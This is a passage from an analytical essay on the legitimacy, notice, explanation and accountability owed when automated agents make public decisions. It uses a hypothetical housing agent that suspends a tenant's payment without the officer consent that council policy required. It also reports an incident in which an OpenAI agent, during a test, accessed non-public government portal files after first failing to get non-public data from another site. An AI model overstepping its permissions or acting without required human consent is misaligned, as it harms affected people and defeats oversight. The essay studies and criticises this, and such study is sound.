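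An operating system may also act on a different reason from the one given for it. The council could publicly defend its January rule by saying that housing money should go to the people entitled to it, and that conflicting records cast doubt on whether someone is. But if the agent learned from past cases to treat forms submitted after midnight as suspicious, it would be acting on a pattern that nobody had justified to the public. An engineer who adjusts a cut-off in a routine update may also change the balance between the two kinds of mistake without anyone having to defend the change.

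### Equal influence over the rules

Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising approach. They think living together limits everyone's freedom under any arrangement, so the real objection to power is that its unequal distribution lets some people decide for others. A democracy answers that objection by giving each citizen equal influence over the common rules. Voters on the losing side may dislike the result, but their say counted as much as anyone else's. Stone and Mittelstadt don't claim this makes the results fairer or wiser.

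Millions of people can't vote on every system, but a representative who decides for them seems to have more influence than they do. To limit that difference, Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three conditions from the philosopher Niko Kolodny: citizens choose their representatives in free elections, candidates put forward clear policies that bind them once elected, and citizens can contest what their representatives do.

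They also answer the objection that the public doesn't know enough about software. In theory, they say, we may have to accept worse decisions to get legitimate ones. But they doubt that companies will adopt principles that cost too much, so they look to insurance for a way to keep experts involved. Legislatures and regulators authorise insurers to sell policies, require them to hold enough capital and forbid them to discriminate, but let the insurers set the premiums. Public bodies could likewise decide who may run an automated system and within what limits, while engineers work out how to comply.

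But a choice can look technical when it isn't. To an engineer, the cut-off in the court example is one number in a settings file, yet it determines whether 40 or 160 people are jailed needlessly. Legislators who set only broad guidelines leave experts to make the kind of choice that Stone and Mittelstadt found too contentious for public reason. Elected representatives could make that choice without understanding the model, by looking at the table and voting on which mistakes they would rather the court made.

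Real democracies also fall well short of equal influence. People with money and time get more attention from politicians, and tenants who depend on housing payments usually have little of either. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process can confer some, although a bad enough one confers none. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular council is good enough. It also leaves out people who can't vote, such as children and foreign residents. A tourist crossing the road in San Francisco has no say over California's rules for driverless cars. But those rules must be defensible to anyone they might hurt, and this protects the tourist. That requirement is closer to Rawls's idea, and Stone and Mittelstadt think the two approaches are compatible.

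Voters can also change their minds after a system starts running, and equal influence means little if the system isn't updated to match. If housing software still applies a repealed rule, the effect on the tenant is the same as if housing officers had defied the people who repealed it, even though no one is defying them.

### Whether automation needs fresh authorisation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates any new demand for legitimacy. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that organisations either use AI within systems that were already coercive or use it without making coercion more pervasive. Courts, for example, detained people before they used risk scores. If the public has authorised courts to do that, it seems unnecessary to authorise them again when they start using risk-scoring software.

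Stone and Mittelstadt answer that automation needs justifying when it creates a new relation of power, regardless of the amount of coercion. They think COMPAS did this both for its maker and for the judges who used it.

Each of them seems right about part of the council's case. The council could already suspend payments, so an agent that only applies its rule doesn't need voters to authorise it again. But if the company that built the agent decided how different two addresses must be before the records count as conflicting, its engineers help decide who keeps their rent money, and no voter authorised them to do so. However, almost any new form or spreadsheet changes how an office makes decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt limit their claim to substantial changes, and people will disagree about which changes are substantial.

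They and Himmelreich are closer on the remedy. All of them would bring AI under democratic control through existing legislatures and regulators.

### Companies that write rules for the public

Some companies write both the software and the rules it follows. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) describes how AI companies teach language models which requests to refuse. In one method, the company writes a list of principles. A model produces pairs of answers to many prompts, another copy of it ranks the answers in each pair against the principles, and the company trains the model towards the preferred answers. Anthropic calls its list a constitution. Lazar describes the first version as a hodgepodge that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and told the model to consider non-western perspectives. Its clauses overlapped and conflicted, and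 none took priority over the others.

Lazar infers that the model does much of the interpreting of the company's rules. When the model refuses a request, the company has set the rule, but often nobody has decided how the rule applies to that case, and the public has authorised neither the rule nor the model's interpretation of it.

Lazar makes a similar point about the Facebook Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedure impeccable. He still thinks it lacks the authority to govern, because it exists only by Facebook's unilateral decision. In his view, the right to govern people has to come from those people, through democratic procedures. He thinks a grave emergency might excuse someone who acts without that right, but that such cases should be rare.

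The public doesn't need a say in every company's rules. A newspaper can decide which letters to print without a vote, and people who dislike its choices can read another one. Lazar accepts that some matters are properly up to one party, and in his earlier essay on power and AI he suggests that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. That seems right, and it explains why a company that controls most people's access to information has more to justify than a hobby forum that bans whom it likes.

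It is harder to say who should do the authorising. Facebook's users live all over the world, and no election includes them all. The insurance model may be the best available, with each country's legislature setting limits on what such companies may decide for its residents. A company would then have public authority for some of its rules in some countries and for none of them in others.

### Whether a machine may take an official decision

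The council's power differs from Facebook's because it comes from public law. Legislation usually gives such powers to a particular official or body, so a voter might well assume that a person will use them. An Australian court has come close to requiring that a person do so.

By November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An officer discussed the request with them both, then typed some details into a template. The computer system used these to generate a letter agreeing to accept about $839,000, a "payout figure" that included an estimate of interest. The officer hadn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later insisted that he still owed most of the interest. He sued,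 arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and couldn't use it again.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the tax office's letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter announced a decision, but the majority found that none had been made because the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much.

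Justice Kerr disagreed. The officer had been doing his ordinary job with full authority, and nothing in the letter would have given Pintarich reason to doubt it. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown a letter by showing that its officer had meant something else. He would have considered whether the officer acted within the agency's normal practice, and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He doubted the majority's view that cases like this would be uncommon, given how much agencies now combine human and automated work.

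An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warns that the tax commissioner could now rely on the absence of a mental process in other cases involving automated correspondence. The academic article *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision".

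In *Pintarich*, an officer chose to send a letter and supplied the details, so the case did not concern a fully automated decision. The majority also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Still, it is hard to see how a program acting alone could satisfy a requirement for a mental process, unless a statute provides otherwise.

Australian statutes increasingly authorise automated systems to make administrative decisions. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, advises departments that a system needs "express legislative authority" to make such a decision under legislation. The provision must also name an official, by position, who bears ultimate responsibility, and it typically treats the system's decisions as that official's own. The note isn't a full statement of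 the law, but it shows how drafters avoid the problem in *Pintarich*. The official is legally the decision-maker, but may never have heard of the case. Naming them lets the public know who is responsible, but doesn't ensure that anyone has considered the person affected.

OPC also warns that parliamentary committees will look closely at any proposal to automate a discretion, because a system may apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual attention. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported on a bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. The bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", defined to cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind". Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate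 decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement and affect people's most basic rights. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August. A clause like the one iTnews described would reverse the approach in *Pintarich* by attributing a state of mind to a machine.

Other Australian politicians want to move in the opposite direction. In November 2025, the government began requiring the use of a tool that sets the level of support for people in aged care. Human assessors collect the information but, according to iTnews, couldn't override the result. The Senate has since passed a bill requiring such tools to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, though by July the lower house had yet to agree. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a wider bill, introduced by an independent politician in September 2026,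 that would create a mandatory framework for automated government decisions. A royal commission recommended such a framework in 2023, after finding that Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme, was unlawful.

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. In the wording given by Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* (discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met) nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (room for judgement about whether they are met). Legislators therefore have to identify in advance the decisions that require no judgement. For example, a provision in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters automate their notices about the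 broadcasting fee, also only where there is no such latitude.

Section 35a took effect on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling), and most German states had adopted it by February 2024 (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*). Guckelberger also describes separate rules for tax and social benefits, which allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case.

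An advantage of the German approach is that elected legislators choose what to automate. But a decision that seems mechanical can still involve unusual cases, such as a child whose recorded birthday is in 2081. A legislative text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, partly addresses this problem. It requires an authority that automates its decisions to take account of important facts that a person supplies and that the automated process would have missed. This helps if the person knows which facts to supply and can do so before the decision takes effect.

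### The council's March rule

The January rule let the agent choose whether to suspend a payment and, within the 30-day limit, for how long. Under section 35a this would almost certainly count as discretion, so the agent couldn't make the choice alone, even if a statute authorised it. A German housing payment might fall under the looser rule for social benefits, but two conflicting official records seem a good reason for an official to handle the case. Under OPC's standard for federal law, a council vote wouldn't be enough either, because legislation would have to authorise the automation.

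Even if the council had whatever legal authority it needed in January, its March policy still required an officer's consent to this suspension. The majority's view in *Pintarich* helps explain what that consent involves. The officer has to reach a conclusion about this household. They could rely on a summary from the agent, but an officer who approved 200 suspensions in one click, without reading any of them, wouldn't have given that consent.

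No officer had reached any conclusion on 3 June, so the majority's reasoning might suggest that there was no decision to suspend. The tenant's payments would still have stopped, and the council could say that there was nothing to appeal against. On the same reasoning, if the agent wrote to promise a year of payments and a family signed a lease because of it, the council could withdraw the promise on the ground that nobody had thought about it.

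Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive official letters, because it stops an agency from benefiting from its own failure to consider a decision. The council would have to treat the suspension as its own decision, and the tenant could ask a court to set it aside because the officer had not consented.

Nothing else in the case makes up for the missing consent. If the tenant agreed to automated processing on the application form, that agreement was hardly voluntary, and at most it covered the rules in force at the time. The councillors had a democratic mandate for the January rule, but they used the same mandate to replace it. The tenant's ineligibility doesn't help the council either. If the agent had passed the file to an officer, the officer might have stopped the payment that afternoon or given the family two weeks to find the rent.

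## Notice, reasons, challenge and the power to stop an action

Suppose the tenant found out about the suspension when the money didn't arrive. Even if an officer had consented to the suspension, the tenant could complain that nobody had warned them, given a reason or told them whom to ask. These complaints are about procedure and don't depend on whether the tenant was eligible.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) groups his requirements for fair procedure by when they apply. Limits on power come before anyone acts. During the decision, the person subject to it must be able to see the evidence and mount a defence. Afterwards, people can challenge the result. For a single action by an autonomous system, this means notice beforehand, a way to stop the action while it is under way, and review later.

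### Why the order matters

A council that wrongly charges someone a library fine can refund it, and the borrower ends up about where they started. But if it wrongly stops a tenant's housing payment, a successful appeal may come too late to save the flat. If the rent is due on 7 June and the appeal takes six weeks, the tenant will not get the money until July.

American courts have had to decide when officials may stop someone's benefits before holding a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court weighed what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.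 It noted that disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and it thought medical reports made mistakes less likely. On that reasoning, a family's rent money seems closer to welfare than to disability benefits.

Waiting often costs little. In an invented example, the council plans to suspend payments to 100 households and is wrong about 10 of them. Two weeks' notice means paying each household another £400. For the 90 who aren't entitled to it, that comes to £36,000 if the council recovers none of it. If the other 10 all use the time to correct the mistake, the council has spent £3,600 for each wrongful suspension it avoids. If only five do, the figure is £7,200. Emergency housing for a family could easily cost more.

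Sometimes advance notice would defeat the purpose of an action. A bank that announces that it will block a transfer gives a fraudster time to try another route. But the bank can hold the payment for a few hours instead of cancelling it, so that a mistake does little harm.

Other actions are too fast for anyone to stop in time. Suppose an agent clearing out a company's storage deletes 50 files a second, and a supervisor takes ten seconds to see the problem and press stop. By then, the agent has deleted 500 files. The company can restore them if it has backups, but otherwise neither the stop button nor a later review will bring them back. The useful protection is one set up beforehand, such as a limit of ten deletions until a person has looked.

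Many developers already limit how long their agents run without intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before intervention. That limits the damage from a long chain of errors, but an agent can still send a payment in a single step.

A stop button also usually belongs to the operator, so the tenant can't press it. The council could give the tenant a similar power by letting any reply to its notice pause the action, so that the payment continues until an officer has read the reply. Some ineligible tenants would reply just to gain time, and the council would have to answer quickly.

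### The publicity requirement

People can't challenge a decision they can't find out about. Lazar builds on this to argue that anyone who governs owes explanations. He uses "governing" to mean settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works, which both companies and states can do. He thinks that when the stakes are high, this power must meet a publicity requirement: the people who authorise it must be able to determine that its holders use it legitimately and have the authority to use it.

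He asks us to imagine a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens could never find out whether it keeps to its limits or whether the right people are in charge. He thinks it is almost true by definition that this state isn't legitimate. He argues partly that nobody can hold officials to the rules without knowing whether they follow them. He also argues from equality that limits on officials give the public some power over them in return, which the public loses if officials act in secret. He thinks officials fail to treat you as an equal if you can't tell whether they are doing so.

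Lazar then compares authorisation to consent. Suppose you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody. A neighbour who sees the friend driving off has good reason to step in, unless the friend can show something like the keys. Similarly, Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of them. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, and you can't tell a constable from a busybody. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables authority over you.

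If legitimacy includes a real chance to contest decisions, officials have to tell people enough to use that chance. This argument holds even if the claim about definition doesn't. That claim can be disputed, because an official who follows every rule in secret has still followed every rule, and a power might be legitimate even if nobody is in a position to know it. The example of the constables doesn't quite settle the matter for autonomous systems either, because constables give orders and the housing agent didn't.

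Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations primarily to the political community, but also to the people affected by particular decisions. They needn't explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. If publishing the details would help people cheat, officials can explain them privately to elected representatives. For example, the council could show its fraud checks to a committee of councillors without publishing them on its website.

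He also thinks that someone subject to an illegitimate decision often has no valid complaint of their own if its substance was justified, except perhaps when due process rights are at stake. The rest of the public still has a complaint, because it has a right to determine who exercises power and how. By this reasoning, the ineligible tenant may have less to object to than the neighbours. That seems wrong, because the family, unlike the neighbours, needed to know about the suspension to plan for it.

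The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that organisations owe explanations to individuals. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), introducing an interview with her, mentions landlords who use automated background checks to reject applicants. The landlords often give little or no reason, so the applicants have no basis for objecting. Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his, and both arguments seem necessary in the applicants' case.

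### Whether an opaque system can meet the requirement

MINT, Lazar's research group, warns in its announcement *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* that opaque systems risk making publicity impossible. The paper itself is less pessimistic, attributing opacity partly to secrecy, which companies could end, and partly to systems that have too many parts for one person to follow or that even their developers can't interpret.

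Lazar holds that citizens need to know what rules such a model applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. They also need to know which people made the choices behind it, and on whose authority, but they don't need a technical account of the model. Much of what they need can come from documents, and from tests that don't look inside the model. If the council suspects that the housing agent reacts to forms submitted after midnight, an engineer can copy a file, change the time to the afternoon and run it again to see whether the suspension disappears.

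These tests can reveal the effect of a factor such as midnight only if somebody thinks to test it. Lazar notes that a model can infer race from other facts, so changing the entry for race alone may reveal nothing. Some predictions are also impossible to check. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, no one will learn what the defendant would have done if released.

Lazar uses this last point against people who think accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients can sensibly prefer the treatment that works better, even if nobody knows why it works, because they can rely on randomised trials and on doctors whose interests match their own. People subject to an automated decision often have neither.

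An opaque system that nobody can interpret might still meet the publicity requirement if its operator can show, well enough for the decision at stake, what the system responds to. If a system is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, it can't meet the requirement, at least until the owner opens it to inspection.

Abiri offers a less demanding alternative for systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain. The operator would publish stable principles describing what the system is meant to do and what it won't do, send short, plain-language letters giving reasons for important decisions, and offer a predictable way to have decisions reviewed. The proposal has some merit because, as *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out, people who ask why a bank rejected their credit card application want a justification and not just a list of causes.

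But a letter can justify a decision without describing how the system made it. If the council's letter gives conflicting records as the reason, and the records do conflict, the tenant may be satisfied. That might win the public recognition that Abiri wants, but nobody would discover that the agent had actually reacted to a form submitted after midnight. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold", and that description fits such a letter.

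The council could fix this by tying the letter to the decision. It could let the agent suspend a payment only when the agent can identify two conflicting records. The reviewing officer would then decide the case afresh from those records. If the officer reaches the same conclusion, the council has a defensible reason for the suspension from then on, though this doesn't justify the agent's suspension of the payment before the review.

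Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, doubt that people have a right to explanations, arguing that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. An audit of 1,000 suspensions would uncover the midnight pattern better than 1,000 letters of explanation. But its results might not arrive until the autumn, too late for a tenant whose rent was due in June. Telling the tenant which records conflict takes little effort and might let them correct a mistake in time.

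In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge argue that people hold this right against businesses. They treat informed consent as continuing after the initial agreement, so a customer who agreed to hand over data can still ask how the company's algorithm later used it.

### Meaningful human control

Explanations don't help much if nobody can act on them. "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, is an attempt to describe when people are still in charge of a system they don't operate directly. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can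 and can't do, be able to act, and recognise their moral responsibility for what it does.

After March, the housing agent no longer tracked the council's reasons. Tracing is also doubtful, because the councillors who understood the policy may not have known how the agent worked, and its engineers may never have heard of the policy. An officer with a stop button wouldn't have solved either problem, because the officer would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

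In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the conditions usable by engineers and organisations. Calvert reviews work on weapons, self-driving cars and healthcare, derives nine principles from it and builds them into a framework. An organisation first maps everyone who can influence the system, from users and remote supervisors close to its operation to designers, regulators and the wider public further away. For each person or group, it asks what they can change, how their decisions reach the machine, and whether they have the knowledge and ability to use that influence. It then chooses the points where a person must be able to step in, and considers what backup it needs if someone fails to.

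For the housing agent, the exercise might produce something like this.

| Who | What they could change | Where control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors | The policy on suspensions | Nobody had to tell them whether the agent followed it |
| Engineers | The agent's rules | Nobody asked them to add the March policy |
| Housing officers | Whether a suspension goes ahead | The agent acted without asking them |
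| The tenant | The facts on the file | The council gave no notice |

Calvert also describes how control can improve once a system is running, as users learn from experience and designers and regulators make deliberate changes. The council had nobody in charge of making such changes. It could have named one officer to receive every new housing policy and switch off suspensions until somebody confirmed that the agent followed the new policy.

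Calvert sets out three policies that writers on weapons have proposed for dividing control between people and machines. People can confine a system to fixed conditions, control every critical event themselves, or monitor the system constantly and intervene when necessary. Monitoring works poorly for an agent that acts faster than people can read. But an hour's delay in stopping a family's rent money would barely affect the council, so it could let the agent prepare the file and leave the decision to an officer.

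Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to build into the framework than tracing, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons for each system. Those reasons can conflict. The finance office wants to stop improper payments, the housing officer wants to keep children housed, and the tenant wants to pay the rent. The agent can't satisfy all of them, and the council can't use the theory to decide whose reasons should take priority. The framework is conceptual, and Calvert doesn't test it on a working system.

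Control by the operator also doesn't give anyone else a say. A landlord who locks a tenant out by remote control may understand the system perfectly, but the tenant still can't challenge the lockout through it. Calvert partly addresses this by drawing on Alfrink and colleagues' research on "contestable AI", which adds explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny. The person who answers a request for review must have the authority to change the decision.

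### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

These safeguards depend on people noticing when a system is wrong. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people were mostly unable to do what the policies required, and that the policies lent legitimacy to flawed systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. This work predates today's systems, so it doesn't prove that human review fails now, but it is a reason to test it. Testing matters because 74% of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied rely primarily on human evaluation.

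Some recent evidence on AI-assisted human review is encouraging. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, so the defendant isn't there to point out errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking debt cases with and without an AI assistant that cited the documents, on a sample of 204. With the assistant, average accuracy on the legal requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points from roughly 88%, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the debt balance, and review time fell by more than 25%.

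But they were checking court papers with an AI's help, which is easier to do well than checking an AI's own decisions. A reviewer can check the page an assistant points to, but may just sign a finished suspension that an agent presents. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that is usually but not always right, and finds that giving them meaningful help isn't simple.

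A good system can make the reviewer's job harder. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warned workshop participants in their instructions that people find errors very difficult to detect when a system is very good at its task. The workshops didn't measure this, but it is plausible because a reviewer of such a system rarely sees a mistake. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, an officer who reviews 50 cases a day sees about one mistake a day. If it is wrong in 0.2%, the officer sees about one every two working weeks and may well stop looking for mistakes in between.

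Which cases reach a reviewer also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. Presumably the second system gave better signs of where it had gone wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing competent reviewers. Its experiment covered one task and one model, and didn't observe reviewers' decisions.

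*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. If staff checked only the cases that the AI flagged, and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions reached the target. If they corrected only 60% of those errors but also used ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 reached it. These correction rates are assumptions, so the simulation can't show how good reviewers are. But it suggests that a council should check some of the cases its software doesn't flag.

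None of these studies measured how often officials catch an agent's wrongful suspensions. The council could find out by slipping test files with known mistakes into the officers' queue, with no real household's money at stake. If officers caught only 6 of 20, the council shouldn't offer human review as a safeguard until their detection rate improved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes known errors and ensuring that reviewers who override the system aren't penalized for missing productivity targets.

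### Rights to explanation and review in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it.

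In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from a German credit agency. The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company makes the final decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An explanation that gave some other reason would not meet this standard. A complex formula wouldn't be enough either, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to Lazar's view that people need to know what a system responds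 to more than how it works inside. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain harmful decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including ones that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the postponed high-risk duties don't apply to these systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unclear how much people can use it before then.

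These rights mostly help people after a decision. The GDPR does require organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, that they make automated decisions of this kind, but this notice doesn't warn a tenant that a system is about to stop their payment.

### What the council owed the tenant

In January, the council should have told everyone who receives housing payments that it was going to use an agent, and what would make the agent suspend a payment. Residents could then have objected to the rule, and households could have corrected outdated records.

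On 3 June, the council should have sent the tenant a notice instead of stopping the money. A useful notice would list the two records, what each one shows and how old it is, the date the payments will stop, about two weeks away, and an officer with the power to keep them going. The tenant wouldn't need to know how the agent's model works to see whether the two records conflict.

Before the two weeks were up, an officer should have read any reply and decided whether to consent, as the March policy required. One family's conflicting records weren't an emergency that justified holding the money at once. The council could fairly have done that if it had strong evidence that someone was using a false identity to collect a large sum, as long as it told the person the same day and had an officer look at the case within a day or two.

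If the payment then stopped, the tenant should have been able to ask a second officer to review the case and get an answer before the next rent day. A suspension under the January rule lasts up to 30 days, so a six-week appeal would end after the suspension did.

The second officer would have found that this tenant was ineligible, so the council doesn't owe them the missing payment. But with two weeks' warning, the tenant could have talked to the landlord or borrowed from a relative. If they had to pay a late fee because the money stopped without notice, the council should probably refund it.

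## Accountability for actions already taken

Refunding the late fee would cover the financial loss, but someone should also have to explain why the council stopped the payment. The people who forgot to update the agent in March may never hear of the case, even if the tenant appeals, because the appeal decides only whether the payment resumes.

In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can be as informal as bad publicity. If a council's head of housing reads a statement to the councillors and leaves before they can ask anything, she has given an explanation but has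 not been held to account.

Responsibility, liability and logging can each exist without accountability. An engineer who left the March policy out of an update may be responsible for the suspension because she could have prevented it, even if nobody ever asks her about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, and the council's insurer could pay the tenant's late fee without anyone explaining what happened. If the agent logs every suspension in a file that nobody opens, the council has a record it could use to explain the suspensions, but it hasn't explained them.

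### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to find information about public spending on medicine. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal held no private data about individuals.

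The access happened early on 19 June, Australian time (some reports say 18 June, the date in the United States). The best account of the following weeks is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had noted the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September, four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

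The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

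On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney with an apology, and Altman declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes his promise that OpenAI will in future notify people before it fully understands what happened. The company had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

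### Who answered to whom

The case involved more than one forum, and they had very different powers.

| Who answered | To whom | For what | What the forum could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Services Australia | The access | Close the portal and ask for evidence |
| OpenAI | The parliamentary committee | The access and the delay | Criticise in public and recommend new laws |
| Services Australia | Its minister, Katy Gallagher | Its handling of the warning | Tell the agency what to change |
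| The government | Parliament | Its own response | Question ministers and, in the end, remove the government |

The table lists no court or police force. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law. In September, though, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, thought the incident "definitely" raised the question of whether it had. The government hasn't published the findings of its review.

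OpenAI had also disclosed the breach voluntarily. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that they currently decide whether to notify anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So for four weeks OpenAI knew about the breach, and nobody else was in a position to ask about it. The hearing was a weak form of accountability, but it still meets Bovens's definition because the committee questioned OpenAI and judged it in public.

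The government also owed an explanation. On 18 September the head of security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". There can be good security reasons for a short silence, but the agency had failed to detect the breach itself, so it also had an interest in a longer one. The emails became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles in September describing the agent's dealings with three other government sites as "entirely normal". But the November timeline shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites before turning to the Medicare portal.

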